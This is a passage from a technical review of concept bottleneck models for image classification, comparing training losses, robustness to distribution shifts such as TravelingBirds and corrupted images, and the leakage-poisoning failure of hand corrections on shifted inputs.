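In training, the first term becomes a concept loss and the second a label loss. The third limits all the information the scores carry about the photograph, including the concept values, which the minimal CBM exempts. Because the objective also rewards information about the label, it can reward a leak. In the example of jays and buntings with one shared concept, a score that reveals the species adds 1 bit to $I(\hat{c}; y)$ and 1 bit to $I(x; \hat{c})$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the leak adds 1 bit of reward and only half a bit of penalty. Galliamov and colleagues define leakage as spurious or task-irrelevant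 information, and their objective is a sensible way to limit that, but it protects much less against hidden information about the label.

The reported results on CUB are nevertheless good. Adding the term to a joint CBM with soft scores raised task accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and cut the oracle impurity score from 4.69 to 2.01. All seven model types compared on CUB gained some task accuracy. On AwA2 the changes were small, with some improvements and some declines.

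The cause of the gains is less clear. When Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information flows during training, plain CBMs compressed the input *more* than the regularised versions did, the reverse of what the penalty should produce. They suggest that plain CBMs discard useful information along with the useless. That may be right, but then lower $I(x;\hat{c})$ can't explain the improvement in these regularised models. Tests of six values of $\beta$ were inconclusive. The regularised models also have a noisy encoder, unlike the originals, which could account for some of the effect.

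### Rehearsing interventions

An ordinary CBM never meets a corrected concept during training, so nothing prepares its label predictor for one. The original CEM came with a remedy called RandInt. In each training step, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace each predicted probability with the true value at random:

$$\hat{c}_j = \begin{cases} c_j\,\hat{c}_j^{+} + (1-c_j)\,\hat{c}_j^{-} & \text{with probability } p_{\text{int}},\\ \hat{p}_j\,\hat{c}_j^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_j)\,\hat{c}_j^{-} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

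With $p_{\text{int}}$ set to 0.25, RandInt corrects an average of 28 of the 112 bird concepts per photograph. When it corrects "blue crown" to present, the label predictor receives only that concept's "present" vector, so the label loss adjusts that vector and not the "absent" one. Each vector therefore learns to help predict the label without the other mixed in.

CEMs trained with RandInt responded much better to interventions than CEMs trained without it, though their task accuracy dropped slightly. The benefit levelled off at around $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$. RandInt did not help the other models in the 2022 comparison, including hybrid CBMs with unlabelled units. Hybrids did respond to interventions in Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 experiments, which put a heavy weight on a similar loss, so the earlier failure probably wasn't inherent to the design.

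RandInt penalises a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or fifty, and it picks concepts at random, which a sensible expert wouldn't do. In *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues address both points with the intervention-aware CEM, or IntCEM. Each training step starts from a random set of corrections and then adds $T$ more, one at a time. A small extra network, the policy, chooses which concept comes next. The total loss is

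$$\lambda_{\text{roll}}\, L_{\text{roll}} + L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}}\, L_{\text{concept}}, \qquad L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\ell_{\text{before}} + \gamma^{T}\, \ell_{\text{after}}}{1 + \gamma^{T}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are the label losses before and after the $T$ corrections, and $\gamma$ is at least 1. With $\gamma = 1.1$, $\ell_{\text{after}}$ gets 62% of the weight after five corrections and 87% after twenty. The model is therefore penalized more for still getting the species wrong after many corrections.

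$L_{\text{roll}}$ trains the policy to imitate an oracle that has access to the correct species. At each step, the oracle picks the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of that species. At test time, a birdwatcher can use the policy to choose which property to check next. According to the paper, IntCEM clearly beats earlier models when it receives corrections and stays competitive without them.

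Both losses train the model to use a true concept value well, without limiting what else the concept's vector contains. In Galliamov and colleagues' tests on CUB, IntCEM had an impurity score of 8.74, the highest of the models compared and nearly twice that of the soft joint CBM. It also had higher task accuracy than that CBM, 75.9% to 70.8%. A model can therefore respond well to interventions on familiar data even when its concept vectors contain a lot of surplus information.

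### Giving each concept its own place

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, works on the geometry of the features. It first transforms a feature vector $q$ into $\psi(q)$, whose entries have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation with each other. It then rotates the axes so that each concept lies along one of them. If $u_j$ is the axis for concept $j$, the rotation maximises

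$$\sum_j \operatorname*{mean}_{x\,:\,c_j = 1}\; u_j^{\top}\psi\big(q(x)\big), \qquad \text{with the } u_j \text{ at right angles.}$$

Unlike the orthogonal loss, this does give each concept its own direction.

Concept whitening makes concept scores uncorrelated, so they can't all closely track concepts that are strongly correlated. For example, if "blue crown" and "blue wing" have a correlation of 0.9 and two uncorrelated scores track them equally well, neither score can have a correlation above 0.85 with its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found that whitening doesn't stop leakage between concepts either. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left concept whitening out of their comparison because it offers no clear way to intervene.

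GlanceNets (2022) build the separation into a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. In outline, such a model with concept labels minimises

$$-\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(y \mid z) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \lambda \sum_j \log p(c_j \mid z_j).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the divergence keeps the distribution of the numbers close to a simple one, $p(z)$, which encourages them to vary independently. The remaining terms are the label and concept losses. Sinha and Zhang describe the design as aligning the concepts with some of the independent factors behind the image and leaving the other factors for whatever the concepts don't cover.

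GlanceNets also have a detector that discards inputs unlike the training data. This is the most direct response to distribution shift of the methods here, but it leaves the discarded inputs without a prediction. The detector may reject a photograph of a jay because there is a car park in the background, even if the bird's crown is clearly visible. It also can't catch leakage on familiar images. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", the training and test images showed the same digits, so there was nothing unfamiliar to discard. In their overview, Sinha and Zhang credit GlanceNets with reducing leakage but not with robustness to small deliberate changes in the input.

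The autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues leaves the features alone and changes how the model predicts the list of concepts. It predicts them in order, each one given the photograph and the values so far:

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}).$$

Suppose a blurred crown is equally likely to be blue or yellow. Separate predictors give each colour a probability of 50%, so drawing the two values independently gives both colours a quarter of the time and neither colour another quarter. The autoregressive model rules out yellow once it has drawn blue. The label predictor receives only the drawn binary values.

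Studies disagree on whether the autoregressive model is less accurate than a soft joint CBM. On CUB, Galliamov and colleagues report task accuracies of 76.1% for the autoregressive model and 70.8% for the soft joint CBM, while Almudévar and colleagues report 75.5% and 77.6%. Almudévar and colleagues also found about as much surplus information in the autoregressive model's underlying features as in a plain CBM's. The model's binary values keep that information from reaching the label prediction but don't remove it from the features.

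Predicting concepts in sequence could cause errors when the relations among concepts change. Suppose a model predicts a jay's wings and tail before its crown, and has learned in training that the crown is then almost always blue. If the jay has a yellow crown, this association gives the model an additional bias toward predicting "blue" that a model predicting each concept separately doesn't have.

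### Wrong labels and deliberate attacks

Some newer losses aim at robustness, though mostly against something other than new images. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* deals with wrong concept labels in the training data. It borrows an idea from the training of language models, where a model learns from which of two answers people prefer. Here the recorded concept values $c$ count as preferred over values $c'$ that the model itself samples:

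$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_0(c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(c' \mid x)}{\pi_0(c' \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the concept predictor, and $\pi_0$ is a prior that cancels out in most of the experiments. For a single concept, let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the recorded value. If the sampled value matches the recorded one, there is no update. If it differs, which happens with probability $1-p$, the ordinary loss applies. The average gradient on the logit therefore has magnitude $(1-p)^2$ instead of $1-p$.

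The paper proves that label noise distorts the preference loss's gradient less than the ordinary loss's, but only in absolute size, and the preference loss's gradients are all smaller. When a model is 90% sure of the truth, a wrong label produces a gradient of 0.81 instead of 0.9, while a right label produces 0.01 instead of 0.1. The wrong label therefore has 81 times the influence of the right one, up from 9 times under the ordinary loss. If one label in ten is wrong and the photographs give no hint which, the ordinary loss settles at 90% confidence and the preference loss at 75%.

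The benefit may therefore come from less extreme scores. In one of the paper's examples consistent with this, a bird's white underparts are blocked out of the image. The ordinary model gives "white underparts" a score of 0.01, which amounts to a confident "absent", while the preference-trained model gives 0.53, a sensible response to missing evidence. The paper reports the same tendency in its wider tests of uncertainty.

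On CUB, the preference loss raised a CBM's task accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0% even without added noise, while the cooperative model reached 76.0%. When the researchers flipped labels more often where the annotators had been less certain, accuracy was 79.3% with the preference loss and 73.3% without it. On CelebA, however, the preference loss lowered concept AUC from 87.3% to 85.7%.

Adversarial training comes closer to the problem of wrong evidence. An adversarial attack searches for a small change $\delta$ to the image that does the most damage, here to one concept:

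$$\delta_j = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x + \delta);\, c_j\big).$$

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) attacks a randomly chosen concept during training and trains on both the original and the altered image. If a model recognises diamonds by their white colour, an attack on "white" also disturbs the "diamond" score. Because the altered image is still labelled "diamond", training pushes the model to base that score on other evidence. With this training, an attack on one concept did much less damage to the others.

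In effect, the attack creates the examples that a correlated dataset lacks. This gives it an advantage over Heidemann and colleagues' weighting scheme, which needs at least a few real images where the two concepts disagree. But resistance to small, calculated changes to the pixels doesn't guarantee resistance to a new background or a snowstorm.

The bottleneck alone offers no general protection against attacks. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks that erase or introduce a concept without changing the predicted label, so users cannot detect them from the label. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) attacked CBMs on generated bird images. The CBMs withstood changes in the image generator's internal space better than standard networks did, but were more vulnerable to changes made through the concepts.

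A loss can also raise accuracy without affecting the concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) first fit a concept layer and then train the label predictor to match an opaque classifier that uses all the image features. This distillation loss narrows the accuracy gap to the opaque classifier. It acts after the concept scores have been learned, so it can change only how the label predictor uses them. If the scores leak information, matching the opaque classifier can push the label predictor to use it.

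### Comparing the losses

These methods have no common benchmark. The soft joint CBM is nominally the same baseline in every paper, but its task accuracy on CUB is 80.1% in Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's paper, 77.6% in Almudévar and colleagues', 75.3% in the preference-loss paper and 70.8% in Galliamov and colleagues'. The papers use different concept lists, networks and training schedules. The nine-point spread is larger than most of the gains reported for these losses, so only comparisons within a paper mean much. The papers also measure leakage differently.

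Tests on shifted images are even rarer, though Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou did test their losses on corrupted photographs. The last column of the table refers to each method's original evaluation.

| Method | What training penalises or enforces | Demand it serves | Main cost | Tested on shifted data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal CBM | Information in a score beyond its concept's value | No extra information | Task accuracy when concepts are incomplete | No |
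| Concept information bottleneck | Information about the input, with a reward for predicting the label | No extra information, in part | Noisy encoder, estimates of information | No |
| RandInt | Wrong labels after random corrections | None directly; helps interventions | Slightly lower task accuracy | No |
| IntCEM | Wrong labels, especially after many corrections | None directly; helps interventions | Simulated corrections in training; high impurity | No |
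| Concept whitening | Uncorrelated features, one axis per concept | No extra information, in part | Accuracy on correlated concepts; no clear way to intervene | No |
| GlanceNets | Poor reconstruction, features far from a simple distribution | No extra information | An image decoder; some inputs get no answer | Has a detector for unfamiliar inputs |
| Autoregressive model | Wrong concept values, given the earlier ones | Accuracy; no extra information reaching the label | Predicts concepts one at a time | No |
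| Preference loss | Sampled concept values that contradict the labels | Accuracy despite wrong labels | Lower concept AUC on CelebA | No, only on noisy training labels |
| Adversarial training | Concept errors on attacked images | Right evidence | An attack for every training step | Only on attacks |

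## Task accuracy under constructed distribution shifts

Researchers usually test robustness by constructing a distribution shift. They paste birds onto new backgrounds, blur the photographs or change how often two features occur together, then measure how often the model still predicts the right label. Concept models often beat standard networks in these tests, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this.

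### Why concepts might help

Koh and colleagues expected concept models to rely less on backgrounds than standard networks do, because a concept shared by many species correlates less strongly with any one background. Suppose 200 species are equally common and each always appears in its own kind of scenery, with blue jays always in forests. A standard network can learn to predict "blue jay" from "forest" because the two are perfectly correlated. If ten species, including blue jays, have a blue crown, the correlation between "forest" and "blue crown" is only about 0.31. For a concept shared by 40 species, it would be 0.14.

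Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, analysed when a set of concepts improves a model. In their setting, a pretrained network has already turned each image into a vector of $d$ numbers, and each concept is a fixed direction among those vectors. A linear model predicts the label either from the whole vector or from its position along the $|C|$ concept directions. If $\omega^*$ holds the true weights and $C^{\perp}$ keeps only what the concepts can't express, the concept set's shortfall is

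$$\varepsilon = \lVert \omega^* C^{\perp} \rVert^2.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, their first theorem gives the ratio of the concept model's expected error to the direct model's, after $n$ training examples, as

$$1 - n\,\frac{d-|C|}{(d+2)(d-1)}.$$

Fewer concepts therefore mean lower error if they suffice for the task. If they don't, the error includes a penalty proportional to $\varepsilon$, which matters more as $n$ grows. As the theorem predicts, sets of under 100 concepts did best on CIFAR-10 with few training images, and sets of over 200 did best with many.

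The formula predicts which model will have the lower error more reliably than it predicts the size of the gap. With $d = 512$, 50 sufficient concepts and 100 examples, it predicts that the concept model's error will be 82% of the direct model's. But the theorem assumes noiseless labels, and 100 noiseless examples are enough to determine 50 weights exactly, so the concept model's error should be zero.

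Their second theorem concerns spurious correlations. Suppose most dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and most cats are indoors, and let $z$ be the direction for "outdoors". A model with a single concept $c$ then has a bias proportional to $|\langle c, z\rangle|$, which is zero only if $c$ and $z$ are at right angles. The concept "floppy ears" might be at right angles to $z$, but "grass" would not be.

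Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested a concept model on 1,700 photographs of dogs and cats, after manually removing concepts related to the surroundings. The concept model was more accurate than a linear model on the full vector, and the gap grew as the training photographs became more unbalanced. It was also more accurate in all 12 tests in which an animal or vehicle appeared in a new context, typically by more than ten percentage points.

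These theorems take the concept directions as given. An ordinary CBM learns its concepts from the biased photographs, and it can learn to predict "blue crown" from the forest background. The theorems therefore support choosing concepts unrelated to the background, but they don't show that a trained concept predictor will ignore the background.

Koh and colleagues derived a separate result about how much data a concept model needs. They compared an independent CBM with a standard model in a linear setting, using each model's excess error, which is the amount by which its squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the training set grows, the ratio satisfies

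$$\frac{\text{excess error of the CBM}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \le \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ measure the noise in the concepts and the label. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$, the bound is $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18. Swapping the two noise levels raises it to 0.92, so the concepts barely help when they are much noisier than the label.

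The bound assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts and that the test data come from the same source as the training data, so it concerns sample efficiency and does not directly cover distribution shift. On the knee X-rays, a sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the data to match a standard network trained on all of it. On the birds, the standard and joint models were more accurate than the sequential model at every training-set size.

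### TravelingBirds

To test robustness to new backgrounds, Koh and colleagues made a variant of CUB called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene photograph from the Places dataset. In the training set, each species has one randomly chosen type of scene, so every black-billed cuckoo is on a forest path. They shuffled the pairings in the test set, so the cuckoos appear in coffee shops. The table compares errors on this test set with those on ordinary CUB photographs.

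| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

On the new backgrounds, the joint CBM is 14.5 percentage points more accurate than the standard network, a gap far larger than the variation between training runs, but it still misidentifies nearly half the birds. It also loses the four-point lead it had over the independent CBM on ordinary photographs. Leaked information about the species could explain this loss if it came partly from the scenery, but the experiment can't confirm that.

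The concept errors more than double. For the joint model, they rise from about 3.5 wrong values per photograph to 7.7, out of 112. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent values at about one to nine on average, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would have an error of roughly 0.10. The joint model's 0.069 is closer to that than to its original 0.031. (The comparison is approximate, because the models for the two datasets trained on different images.)

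The design of the dataset also limits what we can conclude about sharing from the result. Each species has its own type of scene and a single set of concept labels, so the scene determines all 112 concepts in the training set. A network that recognised all 200 types of scene could predict every concept perfectly without using any pixels from the bird.

Sharing a concept across classes weakens its link to any single scene, but all the scenes together still determine the concept, so the background shortcut remains and is only harder to learn. To predict "blue crown" from the background, the network has to sort 200 types of scene into two arbitrary groups, while a blue crown looks much the same wherever it appears.

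The test results suggest that the network predicted concepts mostly from the bird. A network that used only the background would predict the concepts of the species paired with that background in training. Since one concept value in ten is present, those predictions would be wrong up to about 18% of the time. The 7% error is well below that, but high enough that the network may have used the background somewhat.

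The comparison also can't separate the effect of the concept labels from the effect of the bottleneck, because the standard network was trained without those labels. Koh and colleagues' multitask network would have been a useful control, but they report its results only for ordinary photographs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) later used TravelingBirds with test sets both with and without the spurious correlation, mainly to study corrections made by hand.

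### Coloured backgrounds and blond hair

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou replaced the backgrounds of CUB photographs with plain colours. Each species has its own colour, which appears behind it 80% of the time in the training set and the first test set, but only 30% of the time in the shifted test set.

They built a similar test from the male/female task on CelebA. Blond hair is correlated with being female in the training set, and the shifted test set has more blond men. The table gives task accuracy in percent.

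| Model | Birds, same colours | Birds, shifted | Faces, same link | Faces, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 86.9 | 27.7 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| Independent CBM | 81.1 | 30.9 | 93.8 | 76.2 |
| Sequential CBM | 81.2 | 30.8 | 93.8 | 76.1 |
| Joint CBM | 83.6 | 32.9 | 94.7 | 80.1 |
| CEM | 84.0 | 34.0 | 95.2 | 81.0 |
| Cooperative model | 84.9 | 35.4 | 95.4 | 81.3 |
| Cooperative model with orthogonal loss | 85.8 | 36.2 | 95.9 | 82.0 |

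On the shifted birds, every concept model beats the standard network, and the model with both losses does so by 8.5 points. Most of this advantage comes from concept training in general, since the joint CBM already leads the standard network by 5.2 points. Adding the extra label head to the joint model gains 2.5 points, and adding the orthogonal loss gains another 0.8. The reported spreads for the last two models are ±2.5 and ±2.7, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that the orthogonal loss helps against coloured backgrounds. Post-hoc models, which Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested separately, scored 32% to 34%.

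All the models fail badly, and the size of the failure is hard to explain. To score 86.9% when 80% of the backgrounds match, the standard network must identify at least 34.5% of the birds on non-matching backgrounds, even if it gets every other bird right. When 30% match, it should therefore score at least

$$0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 34.5\% \approx 54\%.$$

It scored 27.7%. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 50% for the model with both losses, but that model scored 36.2%. The two test sets must therefore differ in some way besides the share of matching colours, the only difference Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou describe. For example, the non-matching birds in the shifted set might have colours that belong to other species, which could cause more errors than unfamiliar colours would. The ranking of the models may still be right, but the figures don't measure how much accuracy the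 models lose when the share of matching colours falls from 80% to 30%.

The results on faces are weaker evidence that concepts help. The independent and sequential CBMs do no better than the standard network, and the orthogonal loss adds 0.7 points with a spread of ±2.7. Blond hair is also one of CelebA's attributes. If a model uses it as a concept, the label predictor can learn the link between blond hair and women even if every concept score is accurate, so better concept predictions won't remove the shortcut.

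A more direct way to deal with backgrounds is to give the model information about where the object is. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) matches each concept to image patches, and uses a saliency map from a pretrained network to give more weight to patches that seem to belong to the foreground. The paper also penalises similarity between the vectors that represent different concepts, which the concept orthogonal loss doesn't do.

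Xie and colleagues report that their model generalises significantly better to new distributions. But the model receives an estimate of which parts of the image are background, which could make any classifier more robust to background changes. A standard network with the same estimate would be a fairer comparison than one without it.

### Corrupted images and noisy concepts

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou next applied seven kinds of corruption to the test images. These are the task accuracies on CUB, in percent:

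| Corruption | Standard network | Joint CBM | CEM | Cooperative model | With orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.2 | 63.1 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| Blur | 62.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Zoom blur | 56.7 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Snow | 60.1 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Fog | 74.1 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Brightness | 72.0 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
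| Contrast | 53.4 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 64.9 |

The paper's abstract claims higher accuracy "in all distributional shift settings even compared to the black-box models". This holds for average accuracy but not for every corruption. The joint CBM is the most accurate on blurred photographs, and the standard network and CEM are narrowly ahead when the contrast changes. Both margins are within the reported spreads, so these results are better read as ties than as evidence against the new losses.

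A model can score higher on corrupted photographs because it was more accurate to begin with, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it is more robust. The next table gives the lead of the model with both losses over the standard network, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Lead on ordinary images | Average lead on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| AwA2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Cancer scans | 3.1 | 2.5 |

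Under corruption, the lead grows on the animals but shrinks on the birds and the cancer scans, so on those two datasets the new losses seem to raise accuracy generally without adding protection against corruption. The orthogonal loss adds an average of 0.3 points on both the birds and the scans, but its effect on the scans varies widely by corruption, from a gain of 4.5 points to a loss of 3.7.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis of noisy concepts suggests why a bottleneck might offer little protection here. In a linear model, if a concept's true values have variance $\sigma^2$ and its score adds noise with variance $\sigma_u^2$, fitting the label predictor multiplies that concept's weight by

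$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_u^2}.$$

If the noise in a concept's score has a quarter of the variance of the concept itself, the concept's weight shrinks to 80% of its true value. The noise also distorts the weights of the other concepts. The smaller weight is sensible for the training photographs, but blur can make the concept scores much noisier at test time, while the weights stay the same.

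In their third test, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou added noise to the concept values. They divided the 200 bird species into ten groups of 20 and gave each group a different noise level, so the amount of noise was a clue to the species. Task accuracy was 71.0% for the joint CBM, 71.9% for the cooperative model and 72.7% with the orthogonal loss. On AwA2, with groups of ten classes, the figures were 81.3%, 82.5% and 83.2%.

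The orthogonal loss looks somewhat better here than in the other tests, because its gain of 0.8 points on CUB comes with spreads of only ±0.6 and ±0.4. But it's unclear from the description how, if at all, the noise differs between training and testing. If it doesn't differ, this is a test of training with unreliable concept labels rather than of distribution shift.

### Whether the concepts survived

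Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report concept accuracy only for ordinary test images. They report only task accuracy for all the shifted images, so their results can't show whether the concepts kept their meaning.

Suppose a model identifies more jays on coloured backgrounds than a standard network does. It may have become better at detecting blue crowns, or its concept scores may contain information about the bird's silhouette. Pasting a bird onto a new background doesn't change its silhouette, so this information would still identify the species. The second explanation is plausible for the cooperative model, which kept most of its accuracy when Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou removed nine-tenths of its concepts.

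Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) examined the concept scores more directly in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*. They used Waterbirds, a dataset that combines CUB birds with Places backgrounds and has two classes, landbirds and waterbirds. In the training set, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, while the test set is balanced.

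They took concept models trained on the usual 112 bird concepts and fitted a second classifier to predict the *background* from the concept scores. It was right 53.0% of the time for an independent CBM with human concept labels, where guessing would give 50%. With a standard network it reached 90.1%. So the CBM's scores contained almost no usable information about the background. (Kim and colleagues treat this CBM's concepts as yes/no values, which may have removed traces that graded scores would have kept.)

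The CBM also had higher task accuracy in the worst group (the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy), at 85.0% compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Group DRO, which uses no concepts, reached 91.4%. It trains a model to do well on its worst group, but it requires a group label for each training photograph.

Waterbirds is much better suited to sharing than TravelingBirds. Many species appear on water, with all kinds of crowns and beaks, so a water background is a poor predictor of most concepts. Training on concept labels therefore does little to encourage the network to use the background. In TravelingBirds, the background identified the species and hence every concept. Concepts should help when the background predicts the label much better than it predicts the concepts.

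The choice of concepts also affects accuracy. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested models on Waterbirds with a list that included both bird and background concepts. Retraining a linear CBM on the bird concepts alone raised accuracy in the worst groups by about 13 percentage points. Retraining it on the background concepts alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 8 to 11 points but barely changed accuracy on the common combinations of bird and background. These results fit Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's second theorem, in which a concept related to the spurious feature brings the bias into the model.

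The retraining was important. When the researchers deleted the weights on background concepts without retraining the rest of the model, accuracy rose greatly for some groups and collapsed for others, because the remaining weights had been fitted with the background concepts present.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a more extreme failure. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with the digit's colour and its number among the concepts. All the odd digits are green in training, and all the even ones are green in the test set. Every concept model in the comparison learned the link between colour and label and failed on the test set. Detecting green correctly doesn't help a label predictor that treats green as a sign of an odd number.

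A full test would measure concept accuracy and task accuracy on the same shifted images, as Koh and colleagues did with TravelingBirds. With real photographs, this usually means paying people to label new images. CUB's species-level labels are a poor standard for such a test. *Measuring What Matters* counts 123 papers on concept models since 2020, of which 72 used CUB, and lists noisy, missing and subjective labels among the dataset's problems.

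The paper instead uses generated data. One of its two benchmarks has 7,680 fictional robots of two types, with nine yes/no body parts as concepts. The researchers choose the rule that connects body parts to type, how common each robot is and how sharp the images are. Because a program draws every robot, the true value of each concept is known in every image, including the shifted ones.

The generator can also leave out part of a concept's range. "Pointy feet", for example, covers five visibly different shapes, so a researcher can exclude one from training and then check whether the model still recognises it as pointy. This distinguishes a model that has learned the general property from one that has memorised the examples. The same test is difficult on CUB because nobody has divided "hooked beak" into known subtypes.

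The second benchmark uses pictures of Sudoku boards. The 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains all nine digits, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. If each concept prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of misjudging a valid board is

$$1 - 0.99^{27} \approx 24\%.$$

When the label depends on every concept, a small loss of concept accuracy can greatly reduce task accuracy. The reduction may be much smaller on CUB, because its 112 concepts contain a lot of redundant information about the 200 species. The same fall in task accuracy can therefore reflect very different losses of concept accuracy on Sudoku and CUB. The Sudoku generator can also produce boards with missing entries or with letters in place of digits, to test models on inputs unlike any in their training data.

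## Correcting concepts by hand when inputs have shifted

When a model misidentifies a bird in a noisy photograph, task accuracy doesn't show whether the concept scores were wrong or something else affected the label predictor. Interventions, which replace the predicted concept values with the true ones, can help distinguish these causes. If the label depends on the concepts, an intervention should correct it no matter how noisy the photograph is.

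The test is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. If the concepts are enough to identify the species, but the model is still wrong after someone corrects them all, the label predictor is either using the concepts badly or receiving other information from the photograph. If the model is right, we learn almost nothing about its concept predictor, because the person has overwritten all its outputs. Once all its concepts are corrected, a plain CBM with scores from 0 to 1 would give the same answer for a blank image. Partial corrections are a harder test because the remaining scores still come from the shifted photograph.

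### Leakage poisoning

In an appendix, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) reported interventions on their bird images with coloured backgrounds. They suspected that corrections could help users who lack labelled data from the new setting for retraining, provided the corrections take little effort. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* covers many more kinds of shift and explains why corrections sometimes fail.

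Its main experiments use salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen colour values in the image to their maximum or to zero. At the default level, this affects up to 10% of the values. The table shows task accuracy on CUB, in percent, before and after the researchers corrected all 112 concepts.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
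|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 71.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Post-hoc model | 69.0 | 3.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Post-hoc model with side connection | 71.8 | 4.3 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

Without corrections, all three models perform very poorly on noisy photographs. With every concept corrected, the CBM and the ordinary post-hoc model do as well on noisy photographs as on clean ones. The side connection may help slightly on clean photographs, but the five-point gain is within the spread between training runs. On noisy photographs, it lowers the score by more than 33 points, even though the label predictor has the right value for every concept.

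The researchers call this leakage poisoning. A bypass carries useful information about the label on familiar images, but on a shifted image that information can become unfamiliar and cause the label predictor to make mistakes. Correcting the concepts doesn't remove that information. CEMs have the same problem because their concept vectors depend on the image. When the researchers plotted a CEM's vectors in two dimensions, the clean and noisy images formed separate groups, even after the researchers had set every concept to its true value.

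Suppose a model distinguishes blue jays, which have a crest, from indigo buntings, which don't. The vector for "crest present" adds 1 to the jay's score. It also adds an input-dependent amount, which is usually +1 for jays and −1 for buntings. If the total is positive, the model predicts "jay". A clean photograph of a jay gets a total of 2. If noise changes the input-dependent amount to −3, the total falls to −2 and the model predicts "bunting". Confirming that the bird has a crest doesn't help, because the total already includes the 1 for the crest.

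Plain CBMs avoid this because a correction always enters the same number, whatever the photograph. On noisy CUB photographs, correcting about 40% of the concept groups raised the CBM's accuracy to 77.6%, above its uncorrected accuracy on clean ones. But plain CBMs perform badly when the concept set is incomplete. The researchers made incomplete versions of two datasets by keeping 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 animal concepts. These are the task accuracies on clean images, in percent:

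| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 71.2 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| CBM | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| CEM | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

With 22 concepts, the CBM is 18 points less accurate than the CEM. A designer therefore has to choose between a bypass that can cause label errors on shifted images and a strict bottleneck that reduces accuracy on ordinary ones. MixCEM, in the last row, is meant to avoid that choice.

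### A minimum standard for corrected predictions

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* proposes a standard called bounded intervenability. After someone supplies the true values of some concepts, a model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that knows only those values and never sees the image. If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts and $c_S$ their true values, the condition is

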